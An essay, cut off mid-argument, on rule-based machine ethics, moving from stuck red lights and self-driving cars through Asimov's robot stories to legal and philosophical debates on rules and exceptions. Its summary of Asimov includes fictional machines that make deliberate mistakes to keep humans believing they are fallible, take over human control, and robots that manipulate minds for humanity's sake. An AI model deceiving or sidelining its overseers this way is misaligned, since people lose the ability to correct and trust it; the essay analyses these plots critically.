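# Rule-based machine ethics and the risk that strict rules ignore context, from Asimov's laws to self-driving cars

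## What a rule-following machine is, and the two claims in dispute

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in morally acceptable ways when no person is choosing their next action. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns what people do with computers. Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, and the field now covers care robots, weapons, hospital software and self-driving cars. One long-standing proposal is to give the machine rules, meaning explicit statements of what it must, may and must not do. Some philosophers and engineers think rules are the kind of instruction a machine can handle. Others think a machine that sticks to its rules will eventually do something dangerous that any bystander could have foreseen.

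Philosophers call the outlook behind such rules deontology, from the Greek word for duty. A deontologist judges an action by whether it conforms to a moral norm. In the most familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are forbidden no matter how good their effects. The main rival is consequentialism, which judges a choice by the states of affairs it brings about. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, counts only welfare. In a stock example, a surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If only the six lives are at stake, a consequentialist must approve of killing the healthy patient. A deontologist forbids the killing even if it would prevent several others, because on this view people must keep a duty even when breaking it would reduce the total number of breaches.

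Inside a machine the contrast becomes one between two kinds of program. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as inviolable constraints against the maximizing of weighted sums. The summing program lists the actions open to it, estimates the possible outcomes of each, and picks the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

where P is the probability of outcome *o* if the machine does *a*, and V is the value that somebody has assigned to that outcome. Any fact that shifts a probability or a value can change the choice. The constraint program checks each candidate action against a list and throws out whatever fails, and no surplus of value elsewhere buys the action back. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes the usual construction, a "rule-based governor". The machine draws up a plan and submits it to a separate module,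 and it acts on the plan only if the module finds no breach.

Much of machine learning is closer to adding up the value of outcomes than to following rules. In reinforcement learning, a designer assigns numerical rewards to outcomes and the program learns to collect as much reward as it can. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that this fits naturally with judging by consequences alone. Duty-based approaches have been discussed more than they have been built. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of work on making AI systems act on human values, most of the duty-based papers were theoretical analyses.

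People who build a rule-following machine need not be deontologists, though. Some consequentialists judge rules by their results and then judge acts by those rules, and a carmaker can install a red-light rule simply because it prevents crashes. "Rule-based" describes how the machine decides when it acts, not why people gave it the rule.

### What a rule takes in and what it leaves out

A rule has a condition and a verdict. If the situation has certain features, then the action is required, permitted or forbidden. The condition includes only a few features, and any two situations that share them get the same verdict, however much they differ otherwise.

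Idaho's vehicle code, as quoted in East Idaho News' *If a red light won’t change, can you run it?*, requires a driver facing a steady red light to stop and "remain stopped until an indication to proceed is shown". The condition depends only on the colour of the light and whether there is a signal to go, not on the hour, the cross traffic or the state of the wiring. Many junctions have a detector that registers a waiting vehicle and triggers the change to green. If the detector has failed and a car is waiting at three in the morning with nobody else in sight, the condition is still met and the verdict is still to stay stopped. A machine with no other rule will wait until a technician fixes the light.

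In this dispute, "context" means the facts of a particular situation that bear on what should be done but that the rule does not mention. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that its purpose does not require. Red lights exist to keep crossing streams of traffic apart, but the rule to stop at them also applies at an empty junction. A rule is under-inclusive when it misses cases that its purpose does require. For example, when a lorry is about to run its red light, the rule does not stop the car that faces green.

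State legislatures have dealt with stuck red lights differently. Florida has no law that lets a driver pass a red light that never changes, even if the way is clear, according to the Miami Herald. Idaho makes an exception for motorcycles but not for cars. In the Ohio Revised Code, *Operation at intersections with malfunctioning traffic control signal lights* covers every vehicle when the signal is dark or unclear, but covers a failed detector only for bicycles. Since September 2016, Pennsylvania has let any vehicle proceed with caution if the detector fails to register it, according to PennDOT, the state's transport department. Florida's red-light rule is therefore strict on this point, while Pennsylvania's is defeasible, which means that it holds unless a stated or recognised exception applies.

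Writing the context into the rule is harder than it looks. The Missouri House of Representatives' *SB 368*, a bill about motorcycles and bicycles, would excuse a rider for crossing on red after a complete stop if the light has been red for "an unreasonable time", the signal is apparently faulty or has apparently failed to detect the motorcycle, and no vehicle or person is close enough to be an immediate hazard. Pennsylvania's law gives no waiting time, and PennDOT and the state police advise drivers to use common sense. A person can follow that advice, but a programmer has to choose a number of seconds. If the number is 120, the car waits at 119 seconds and goes at 121, although neither number depends on whether the light is broken.

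### The two claims

The computability claim is that rules suit machines because they give judgment a structure that a computer can work through. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Powers called rules "computationally tractable". Rules are also attractive because people can inspect them. An engineer can read the list, test the program against it and, after an accident, name the rule that produced the behaviour. Nallur uses "constraints" to mean statements of what must never happen, and notes that a machine that provably satisfies one will, with mathematical certainty, never enter the state it excludes.

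The context claim is that strict rules ignore context and can therefore produce dangerous behaviour. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) present both claims in a single paragraph about self-driving cars in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*. The claims are compatible, because a procedure can be easy to compute and still give the wrong answer. People still disagree about how often strict rules go wrong, how badly, and whether the alternatives do better.

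A summing program would cross at the stuck light, because the chance of a collision is tiny and the delay keeps growing. By the same arithmetic, it might also cross at a working red light, relying on its own estimate that the street is empty. The red-light rule doesn't use that estimate, so nobody has to trust it.

### The context claim in five steps

If context means relevant facts that the rule does not mention, then every rule leaves out some context as soon as such facts turn up, and to observe that a rule has done so proves very little. The claim about danger needs a longer chain:

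1. Omission: the rule leaves out some fact of the situation.
2. Relevance: that fact matters to what should be done here.
3. Knowability: the machine could have known the fact.
4. Obedience: the machine follows the rule anyway.
5. Harm: damage follows, or a higher risk of it.

The context claim is that strict rules are dangerous because they ignore context. A story, an experiment or a crash report supports it only if every step holds.

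Whether a rule leaves out a decisive fact depends on its exact wording, and so on where the car is. Pennsylvania's rule accounts for a dead detector at a traffic light, but Florida's does not. For a machine, the relevant wording is in its software, which may be stricter or looser than the statute.

Deciding which facts are relevant takes judgment, and people can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with engineering. Everyone agrees that the colour of the car is irrelevant, and most would agree that a failed detector is relevant. But the surgeon's critic thinks the five dying patients are no reason to kill the sixth, and someone who complains that the rule against killing "ignored" them is really disputing the rule. The context claim is easier to defend for traffic rules, because few people think a red light should be obeyed for any reason other than preventing collisions.

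People often use hindsight when judging what a machine could have known. A car can time a traffic light but cannot directly observe the detector's circuit, and the Miami Herald notes that a light that seems stuck may only be slower than people are used to. If the machine could not tell a broken signal from a slow one, a program that weighed consequences would have had the same poor information, so the rule is not to blame. But designers decide what a machine senses, and a team that has settled on a rule with two conditions has little reason to install sensors for a third. A machine therefore sometimes lacks information because of an earlier design choice rather than a limit of technology.

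Obedience means that the rule caused the behaviour. A car that sits still at a red light may be obeying, or it may have lost its data connection. The Miami Herald reported that three driverless Waymo taxis blocked a street in Atlanta, each stopped at the line before a broken light that was flashing red. Strict obedience to the signal did not keep them there, though the case resembles the stuck-light example. A flashing red ordinarily means stop, then go when the way is clear.

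The everyday example is weak evidence of harm. Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and the risk of obeying a rule must be compared with the risk of the best alternative open to the machine. A car that waits at a dead junction at three in the morning wastes its passenger's time. The wait becomes dangerous only if something else is added, such as an ambulance behind the car or impatient drivers who swing around it into the oncoming lane. These additions are realistic enough, but someone has to show that they happened, or at least how likely they were.

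### Four faults that look alike

People file several other failures under "the machine followed its rules too strictly". The remedies differ, so it pays to keep them apart.

A badly written rule gives the wrong result in the ordinary cases it was meant for, and can be fixed by redrafting. "Stop whenever a red light is visible", for example, would halt a car behind every set of brake lights. This fault is the hardest to distinguish from a failure of context, because after any accident somebody can name an exception the drafters should have included. Defenders of rules will say that each such accident exposes one bad rule, which has now been fixed. Critics answer that there will always be more exceptions. Nallur partly agrees with the critics, arguing that a designer must decide in advance which rules to include, and that a machine running on those fixed rules will cope badly with situations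 nobody anticipated. A fair test is whether a competent drafter, knowing what people knew at the time, would have foreseen the case. Such a drafter would easily foresee a stuck light, so a car with no provision for one is as much a case of poor drafting as of anything else.

Two sound rules can also conflict, as when the light is red and a police officer is waving the car through. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that police sometimes need drivers to follow their instructions instead of the posted rules. One of the machine's rules already covers police officers, but the machine lacks a ranking of the rules or the ability to recognise which one applies. Such conflicts especially weaken the computability claim. Nallur reports that the researchers who first built governors in formal logic found that even simple contradictions between situations and rules made it hard to guarantee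 the machine's behaviour, and that guarantee was much of the reason for using logic.

Applying a good rule to wrong facts is a failure of perception. The car's camera picks up a red shop sign, the software classifies it as a traffic signal, and the car stops in moving traffic. The rule specifies the right feature, but the machine has misread it, and a flexible program given the same misreading could stop there too. Safety specialists often group this fault with the badly written rule. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances* defines a rule-based mistake as misapplying a good rule or applying a bad one. That grouping makes sense for training staff, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to replace the rule or the camera. Human error research also recognizes genuine context failures. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*,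 which outlines a 1990 classification of errors by the psychologist James Reason, lists "first exceptions" among the ways people misapply good rules. In these cases, someone for whom a rule has always worked meets the first case where it does not, and applies it anyway.

Last, the machine may break the rule. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour* describes violations as usually deliberate departures from procedure by staff who intend no bad outcome. This description applies only loosely to software. A car may run a red light because of a bug, or because its planner weighs the light against other factors and rates crossing above waiting. Either way, the car has broken the rule, and a resulting crash is, if anything, an argument for holding it to its rules more strictly.

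## Asimov's Three Laws and how they fail in his own stories, 1942–1985

The best-known rules for machines come from magazine fiction. Isaac Asimov, an American chemist and science-fiction writer, began writing robot stories at the age of twenty. He had grown tired of the stock plot in which a robot destroys its maker, and he wanted his robots to be products of ordinary engineering. In 1940 he and his editor, John W. Campbell, worked out the safeguards that such engineers would build in. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, a story in the March issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, put all three into print together for the first time:

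- First Law: a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
- Second Law: robots must obey the orders that human beings give them, unless an order would conflict with the First Law.
- Third Law: robots must protect their own existence, provided that this conflicts with neither of the other two.

Read literally, the Three Laws are in strict order of priority, so any breach of a higher law outweighs all breaches of lower ones. A robot must refuse an order to hit someone, and it must walk into a furnace if a human tells it to and nobody else is at risk.

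The First Law forbids a robot to harm humans and also requires it to rescue them, but doesn't rank either duty above the other. A robot surgeon that must either kill one patient or let five others die therefore breaks the First Law whichever it does. A typical deontologist avoids this conflict by treating the ban on killing as stronger than the duty to save.

Asimov used such gaps to generate plots. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part analysis for computing professionals, Clarke (1993) quotes his later remark that the laws had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts new stories needed. Asimov added, with relief, that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words. Because he chose situations in which the rules fail, his stories can show how a failure might happen, but not how often it would.

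### "Runaround" and the robot that went in circles

The story is set in 2015. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have just arrived on Mercury to see whether an abandoned mine can reopen. The photo-cell banks that protect them from the sun are failing, and they need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends their only modern robot, SPD 13 or "Speedy", to the nearest of three selenium pools, seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy has not come back. Donovan has tracked its radio signal and found it roughly circling the pool, with four laps in two hours. The men can't fetch the selenium themselves because their suits withstand direct sunlight for only about twenty minutes. When they ride out on two older robots and call Speedy by radio, it sings Gilbert and Sullivan at them and runs off.

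Powell explains that each law sets up a "potential" in the robot's brain, something like a voltage, and that these potentials oppose one another. Donovan had given his order casually, so the Second Law potential was weak. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this model because an SPD robot costs as much as a battleship. Volcanic activity near the pool threatened Speedy, and the danger grew as he approached it.

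Asimov gives no figures, but some invented ones illustrate the mechanism. Let *r* be the distance from the pool in arbitrary units. Suppose that the order pulls Speedy in with a constant strength of 2, while the danger pushes it away with a strength of 20/*r*. They balance where

20/*r* = 2, so *r* = 10.

At *r* = 8 the push is 2.5, and Speedy retreats. At *r* = 12 the push is about 1.7, and the order draws Speedy in again. Neither force depends on direction, so Speedy can circle the pool indefinitely at the distance where they balance. A firmer order, with a pull of 5, moves the balance to *r* = 4, still short of the pool. Raising the danger moves it outwards. The men try this with oxalic acid, which would corrode the robot, and Speedy settles into a new path.

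Powell finally walks out into the sunlight, deliberately putting his life in danger. On the invented scale, a man in mortal danger might exert a First Law pull of 1,000, against which 2 and 20/*r* are negligible. Speedy recovers and rescues him. In Robohub's retelling, the men instead tell Speedy that they will die unless it brings the selenium. That version has a neater moral, because supplying a missing fact is enough to fix the problem. In Asimov's version, Speedy is already too confused to take in new instructions.

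In both versions, Donovan's order did not mention that the men would die from the heat without the selenium. Yet "Runaround" is a poor example of strict rules ignoring context, because the First Law's duty to rescue already covers men in that danger. Nobody told the robot about the danger, so the case fails at the step of knowability.

It also fails on obedience. As Powell recites the laws, an order outranks self-protection, even if somebody gives it casually. A robot that strictly obeyed this ranking would have gone straight in, because at no distance would the danger have balanced the order. Speedy circles because its brain weighs the laws against each other instead of ranking them, which makes it similar to the summing program.

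Strict obedience might have been worse, because Speedy could have been destroyed at the pool, leaving the men with neither robot nor selenium. The sensible course was to try one of the other two pools. Donovan wanted selenium and had no reason to care which pool it came from, but he had named one, and Speedy kept to it. This is a better example of ignored context than the one readers usually take from the story, and the problem lies more in Donovan's order than in the laws.

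Clarke treats the deadlock as a case of Buridan's ass, the puzzle of a donkey that starves midway between two equal piles of hay. He suggests that a robot should recognise such a standoff and then either choose arbitrarily or move a short distance and reconsider. In the numerical example, a short move would not help because Speedy would drift back to *r* = 10, so the robot would have to pick one course and stay with it. The robots in Asimov's later novels do this, which suggests he came to think engineers could fix this fault.

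### Three stories about the First Law

In other stories, the problem is the wording of the First Law. In "Liar!" (1941), as Clarke summarises it, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells questioners whatever they hope to hear. The robot has more context than any human adviser could have, but the meaning of "harm" is still a problem. A definition limited to bodily injury would let the robot be cruel in conversation, while one that includes disappointment prevents it from delivering bad news, even to someone who will suffer more on discovering the lie.

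In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), some people work near gamma radiation for periods too short to harm them, but their robots keep rushing in to rescue them, and the radiation destroys the robots. The duty to rescue is over-inclusive because it covers people who need no rescuing. Officials therefore obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause against allowing harm through inaction. The shortened law is under-inclusive in a way they had not foreseen. A robot could release a heavy weight above a man without breaking the law, because it would know that it was quick enough to catch the weight. Once the weight was falling, no rule would oblige the robot to catch it.

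A narrower amendment, exempting only exposures below a stated dose and duration, would have prevented that trick, though the robots would then have had to judge whether a worker was about to stay too long. The story supports the critics of rules in one respect, because it shows that a seemingly small fix can create a problem elsewhere. But a competent drafter might have noticed that deleting half a safety rule would affect more than radiation exposure.

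In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), calculating machines run the world economy and apply the First Law to mankind as a whole. They will do minimal harm to an individual to spare a larger number of people. According to Clarke, they also make deliberate mistakes so that people will keep believing that the machines are fallible and that humans are necessary. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist of the series, concludes that detailed human control is over. The machines have followed their highest rule, and people are safe and prosperous. Whether this is a failure depends on whether being managed for one's own good is a harm, and the First Law does not settle that question.

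### The Zeroth Law and the price of a wider rule

Asimov made the extension explicit in *Robots and Empire* (1985). Under the original First Law, a robot must protect the person in front of it even if doing so endangers humanity. One of the novel's robots foresees a catastrophe and complains that it can only follow the laws. The robots eventually conclude that another law takes priority over the First: a robot "may not injure humanity, or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm". Asimov numbered it zero so that lower-numbered laws would still take priority, and he added an exception to each of the other laws for cases where they conflict with it.

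The new law lets a robot consider far more context, including plagues, wars and distant generations, whereas the old law confined it to identifiable people in danger. But the robot must also predict what its action will do to everyone. One of Asimov's characters objects that the First Law concerns individuals and certainties, while the new one concerns "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke points out that the certainty was partly a convenience of fiction, because harm to individuals also involves probabilities. Harm to all humanity is still far harder to estimate than harm to individuals.

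The Zeroth Law is worded as a prohibition on harming humanity, but to apply it a robot must do nearly everything that a program for adding up harms and benefits would do. It may even have to kill one person to save many, which the First Law was meant to prevent. Nobody can check whether a robot has injured humanity in the way an inspector can check whether it struck somebody.

Asimov's own stories show the problems with the Zeroth Law. Giskard, the first robot to act on it, harms individuals for the sake of the species, and his uncertainty about whether he chose rightly destroys his brain. In a sequel published the following year, another robot admits that in practice they could never decide what injured humanity. The law also poses a political problem, because the robots reasoned their way to it themselves and no legislature or manufacturer adopted it. Clarke observes that robots under the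 revised laws treat people more paternalistically, and one with telepathic powers even manipulates minds.

### Critics of the laws

Clarke reads the stories as thought experiments in engineering and concludes that together they refute Asimov's initial idea that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. Much of his argument concerns the judgment robots need to apply the laws. In the first robot story, a robot snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. It has to weigh a small, certain harm against a large, threatened one, but the First Law doesn't specify how. The laws also can't prevent harm that robots don't know they are causing, as when one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it to a man, poisoning him.

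Clarke then tries to write down the unstated laws that Asimov's robots must be following. A robot must do the job it was built for, obey the robots set over it, and not help to build a robot that is free of the laws. As the list grows, the laws lose the brevity that made them attractive. This seriously weakens the computability claim, because people can inspect three rules far more easily than a long code with exceptions. The stories give coherent examples of rules failing, which is enough to counter a promise of perfect reliability, but "refute" is too strong a word for what fiction can do. Clarke does not show that a machine without rules would do better, and he grants that human decision-makers routinely make mistakes.

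The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson objects to the content of Asimov's laws. *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) remarks that people who first hear of machine ethics often suppose Asimov has already solved it. Her earlier paper, *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, argues that Asimov himself came to reject the laws. Her evidence is "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), in which the robot Andrew wins his legal freedom but remains bound by them. On his way to a library, Andrew meets bullies who order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey, and it overrides the Third, which requires him to protect himself. The First Law forbids him to fight back if he might hurt them, so he is helpless until a passing human friend saves him.

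Anderson argues that Andrew meets most of the conditions philosophers have proposed for having rights, so it is wrong to bind him in this way. For machines without rights, she borrows an argument about animals from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly, but that being cruel to animals makes a person hard towards people too. By the same reasoning, laws that allow the abuse of humanlike robots would make people more likely to abuse one another. In the story, the bullies do turn on Andrew's rescuer, but the argument depends on a claim about human psychology that a fictional scene cannot establish.

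Anderson's complaint is compatible with giving machines rules. She thinks a machine could follow a consistent set of principles better than most people do, because it would not get carried away by emotion, and she prefers several duties that can outweigh one another to a single absolute duty. Still, the scene shows a rule failing because it ignores context. Under the Second Law, it matters that a human being gave the order, but not who he is or why he gave it.

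In 2009, the engineers Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University addressed that omission in three alternative laws. Their second law requires a robot to respond to people as their roles warrant. It might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds his authority to have a superior confirm the request. Under this law, Andrew would not have had to obey his bullies. Their third law lets a robot protect itself as long as it can hand over control smoothly to somebody else. Their first law binds people instead of robots. It forbids anyone to deploy a robot unless the people and the machine, as one working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.

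Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) quotes Woods as saying "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot". Murphy and Woods thought that Asimov had made the wrong party responsible for safety. Robots of their day could not recognise human beings without error, let alone judge what would harm them, and after an accident a court would look to the manufacturer or the owner. They wanted designers to fit recorders like those in aircraft, and to build in a safe response to a lost radio signal, which many robots lacked. These duties are useful and a regulator can check them, but they leave the machine's own choice largely open. A robot that must respond "as appropriate" needs the judgment of context that Asimov's robots lacked, and Murphy and Woods acknowledged that providing it would take a good deal of research.

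### The laws as design priorities

Programmers have since put versions of the laws into real robots, and others have rewritten them for cars. Clarke rejected the laws as a control system but proposed using them as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain machines. A designer can decide in advance much of what a robot would have to judge on the spot. The laws also protect everyone equally, including people who neither own the machine nor paid for it. Clarke contrasts this with ordinary computer systems, which organisations build chiefly for their own benefit.

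Asimov made a similar defence. He thought the laws merely stated what people already expect of any tool, which is that it should be safe to use, do its job unless that becomes unsafe, and last unless safety or the work requires its destruction. A ground-fault circuit interrupter, for instance, cuts the power when some of the current fails to return along its proper wire, because the missing current may be passing through a person. The device puts safety above function, as the First and Second Laws do, but it uses almost no information about context, so it will also cut off a freezer full of food over a leak that endangers nobody. People accept this because spoiled food is a minor harm compared with an electrocution, and because they can reset the switch.

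## What philosophers and lawyers said about rules and exceptions, 1930–2006

Philosophers were arguing about harmful obedience to rules long before Asimov. In 1797 Immanuel Kant answered the French writer Benjamin Constant, who had challenged the principle that lying is always wrong. In the case Kant discussed, a friend is hiding in your house from a man who means to kill him. The man asks whether your friend is inside, and you cannot avoid answering. Kant held that you must tell the truth. Moran and von Platz write in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, a reference entry on Kant's reply, that few works of philosophy have provoked more controversy. Timmermann (2025) reports in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* that interpreters call Kant's essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse".

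Kant had two main reasons for saying that you must not lie, even to a murderer who asks where your friend is. He thought that even a kind lie wrongs everybody, because it weakens the trust in people's word that contracts depend on. He also thought that liars become responsible for what follows. Suppose you say that your friend has gone out, not knowing that he has just climbed out of a window. If the murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him, Kant would hold you partly to blame. If you had told the truth, the neighbours might have seized the murderer while he searched the house.

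The householder is less ignorant than the argument about blame implies. A lie might lead to harm, but the truth is much more likely to, and someone who has to answer at once can only go by what is likely. The case therefore satisfies all five steps of the context claim. The rule against lying leaves out the questioner's purpose, the purpose matters, the householder knows it, and if he obeys the rule his friend will probably die. The argument about trust is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what happens when everyone may make exceptions. Some interpreters think Kant was writing about law, which depends on truthful declarations, rather than private morals.

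### Ross and the broken appointment

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross considered someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Most people think he should break the promise. Kant, as Ross read him, could not agree, because he held to a strict priority order in which duties such as keeping promises and telling the truth always come before the duty to relieve distress.

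Ross also rejected the explanation G. E. Moore would have given, which is that breaking the promise produces more good. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would do A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good to B, to whom you have promised nothing. If Moore were right, you would have to break your promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thought only a much larger difference could justify breaking it.

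His own proposal was the prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty in the same situation overrides it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), this was the most innovative part of his theory. He listed seven such duties, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and not lying
- reparation for one's own wrongs
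- gratitude
- justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to merit
- beneficence
- self-improvement
- not injuring others

Ross considered the duty not to injure stricter than the duty to help. He thought an overridden duty still has some force, so the man who misses his appointment should feel some compunction and make it up to his friend. He compared such a duty to gravity, which always pulls on a body even though the body's motion depends on every force acting on it.

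Ross's view handles the murderer at the door easily, since protecting a friend's life outweighs being truthful to his would-be killer. But Ross had no procedure for weighing duties. He thought the general duties were as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic, while a verdict on a particular act was never more than a considered opinion. He compared reaching a verdict to judging the beauty of a whole poem, which nobody can deduce from a list of its merits and faults. He answered the complaint that this left people without a principle by saying that Moore's followers were no better off, since they too must rely on an opinion about which good is greater when they choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure. That is a fair answer to Moore, but it won't satisfy anyone who wants a rule that different people will apply in the same way, because two honest people can start from the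 same seven duties and the same facts and still disagree.

### Vehicles in the park

Judges face a similar difficulty with statutes, except that they are supposed to apply rules somebody else wrote. In 1958 the *Harvard Law Review* published a debate between H. L. A. Hart of Oxford and Lon Fuller of Harvard. The debate was mainly about whether law and morality are separate, but readers remember it for Hart's hypothetical rule banning vehicles from a public park.

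Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in the park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can apply the rule as it stands to cases in the core, but logic cannot settle those in the penumbra, where the judge needs some idea of what the law ought to be. Without one, a judge might rely on whatever features earlier cases shared. In an example from Pomona College's course notes, *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), those cases all involved four-wheeled things that travel on land and can carry a person, so a judge who treated these features as the test would let helicopters land in the park but keep wheelchairs out.

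Hart was answering the legal realists, American scholars who stressed how often written law fails to determine what a court decides. He thought they had mistaken the penumbra for the whole. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer gave an example of what they missed. A man arrives in a pickup truck with his family and a picnic, sees the "No Vehicles" sign and turns round, so no court ever hears about him. Anyone who collects cases in which rules failed will have the same problem, because a rule leaves few records when it works.

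Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that even a rule's core of clear cases depends on words alone. He imagined patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal, as a memorial, in a park where vehicles are banned. The truck still runs, so it seems to be a vehicle, but as a memorial it wouldn't disturb the quiet or endanger anyone. Fuller argued that an ordinary car is an easy case only because allowing it would defeat any purpose the rule might plausibly have.

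He added a second example, a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. Another man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, but if the law exists to stop people from using the station as a bedroom, the man with the blanket is the one to fine. The law is over-inclusive because it covers the passenger and under-inclusive because it misses the other man.

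Schauer prefers Fuller's station example to his truck example, since people can quibble about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger is certainly asleep. He also thinks Fuller misunderstood his own examples. The truck is a problem only because "vehicle" has a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule. This seems right. The words of a rule often do give an answer, and when that answer is bad, the official has to decide whether to follow it.

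Courts have sometimes followed a statute's literal wording and sometimes departed from it. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather, who had named him in his will. New York's statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the judges refused to let him inherit. Schauer notes that many other courts have allowed people to inherit from someone whose death they had helped to cause. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a statute required certain filings "prior to December 31", and the claimants filed on December 31. Congress had almost certainly meant to include the last day of the year, but the Supreme Court enforced the words as written.

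A rule that is clear but gives a bad result poses a different problem from a rule whose words stop being clear. Hart drew on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that even a precise term can become vague when something unexpected turns up. J. L. Austin's example was a bird that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. Nobody could blame a drafter for failing to provide for that, but a sleepy passenger in a railway station is much easier to foresee.

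In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart went further and suggested that legal rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Schauer considers this a mistake, because a legal system can decide to tolerate some bad results to keep judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting its rules. Hart later conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose to decide what belongs in its core. He still differed from Fuller, who thought that attention to purpose was part of what makes something law.

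### Smart, Rawls and "rule worship"

In "Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism" (1956), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart attacked utilitarians who judge rules, but not acts, by their consequences. He thought that if people accept a rule because following it usually does good, it is superstition to obey it when they know that breaking it will do more good. He called this "rule worship".

In one of Smart's examples, a man dying on a desert island asks his companion to give his fortune to a jockey club. The companion promises and is later rescued. A hospital could do far more good with the money, and since nobody else knows about the promise, breaking it will not weaken anyone's trust in promises. Smart would give the money to the hospital. He still thought rules of thumb were useful, because people are often short of time and tend to miscalculate in their own favour. At least one of these problems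 affects most people tempted to break a promise, though not the companion, who has plenty of time and no stake in the outcome.

John Rawls partly defended rules in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955) by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. A legislator would justify punishment by its future effects, such as less crime, while a judge would justify sending a particular man to prison by the burglary he committed. A utilitarian can accept both justifications, and so need not favour jailing an innocent man whenever it would deter others. Giving officials the power to do that would create a different institution, which Rawls named "telishment". Its designers would have to consider how officials might abuse the power and how citizens would feel about never knowing whether a convict was guilty.

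Rawls thought Smart's kind of argument treats every rule as a summary of past decisions, so that anyone may set a rule aside after finding a better answer. Some rules instead define an activity. A batter in baseball is out after three strikes. If he asked for a fourth because it would be best on the whole, people would assume he was joking. Similarly, the point of a promise is to give up the freedom to reconsider the matter on general grounds.

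This defence works best for activities that cannot exist without their rules. Nobody can strike out without the rules of baseball, but people can drive across a park whether or not a rule forbids it. Rawls's distinction also leaves open which exceptions a practice should contain. The practice of promising could include an exception for promises made on desert islands, and the ban on vehicles could include one for ambulances. But David Lyons pointed out in 1965 that if people may add an exception whenever breaking the rule would do more good, the rule will permit exactly what a case-by-case calculation would recommend.

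### Schauer's defence of imperfect rules

Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) summarised the theory of his book *Playing by the Rules*. A rule covers a class of events, whereas a command may concern only one. Whoever writes the rule has some justification in mind and chooses a feature that usually goes with it. A state that wants responsible drivers, for instance, might set a minimum age of sixteen, which bars some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. In a review of the book, DeCew notes that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective, since any generalisation will get some cases wrong.

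For Schauer, something is a rule only if people follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. He calls this entrenchment. Suppose a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed" and a customer arrives with a well-behaved guide dog. If the staff treat the sign as a rule of thumb for avoiding nuisances, they will let the dog in, but then they are following a policy on nuisances rather than a rule about dogs. If the rule is entrenched, the sign gives them a reason to refuse, even though this dog will bother nobody.

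Between these positions, an official might decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule as one of them, or might apply the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to. Schauer thinks American law mostly works in the second way, which would explain why the same system produced both *Riggs* and *Locke*. Critics object that officials cannot know whether a strong reason exists without examining everything, so the rule no longer simplifies their task. Schauer answers that officials need only take a quick look and follow the rule unless they see an obvious reason not to. An ambulance with its siren on would count as an obvious reason, but a driver's long story about a sick aunt probably would not.

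One familiar reason to follow a rule even when it gives the wrong result is predictability. The family with the picnic can plan its day if people follow the sign as written. Schauer accepts this reason but thinks people often overstate it, and he relies mostly on two others.

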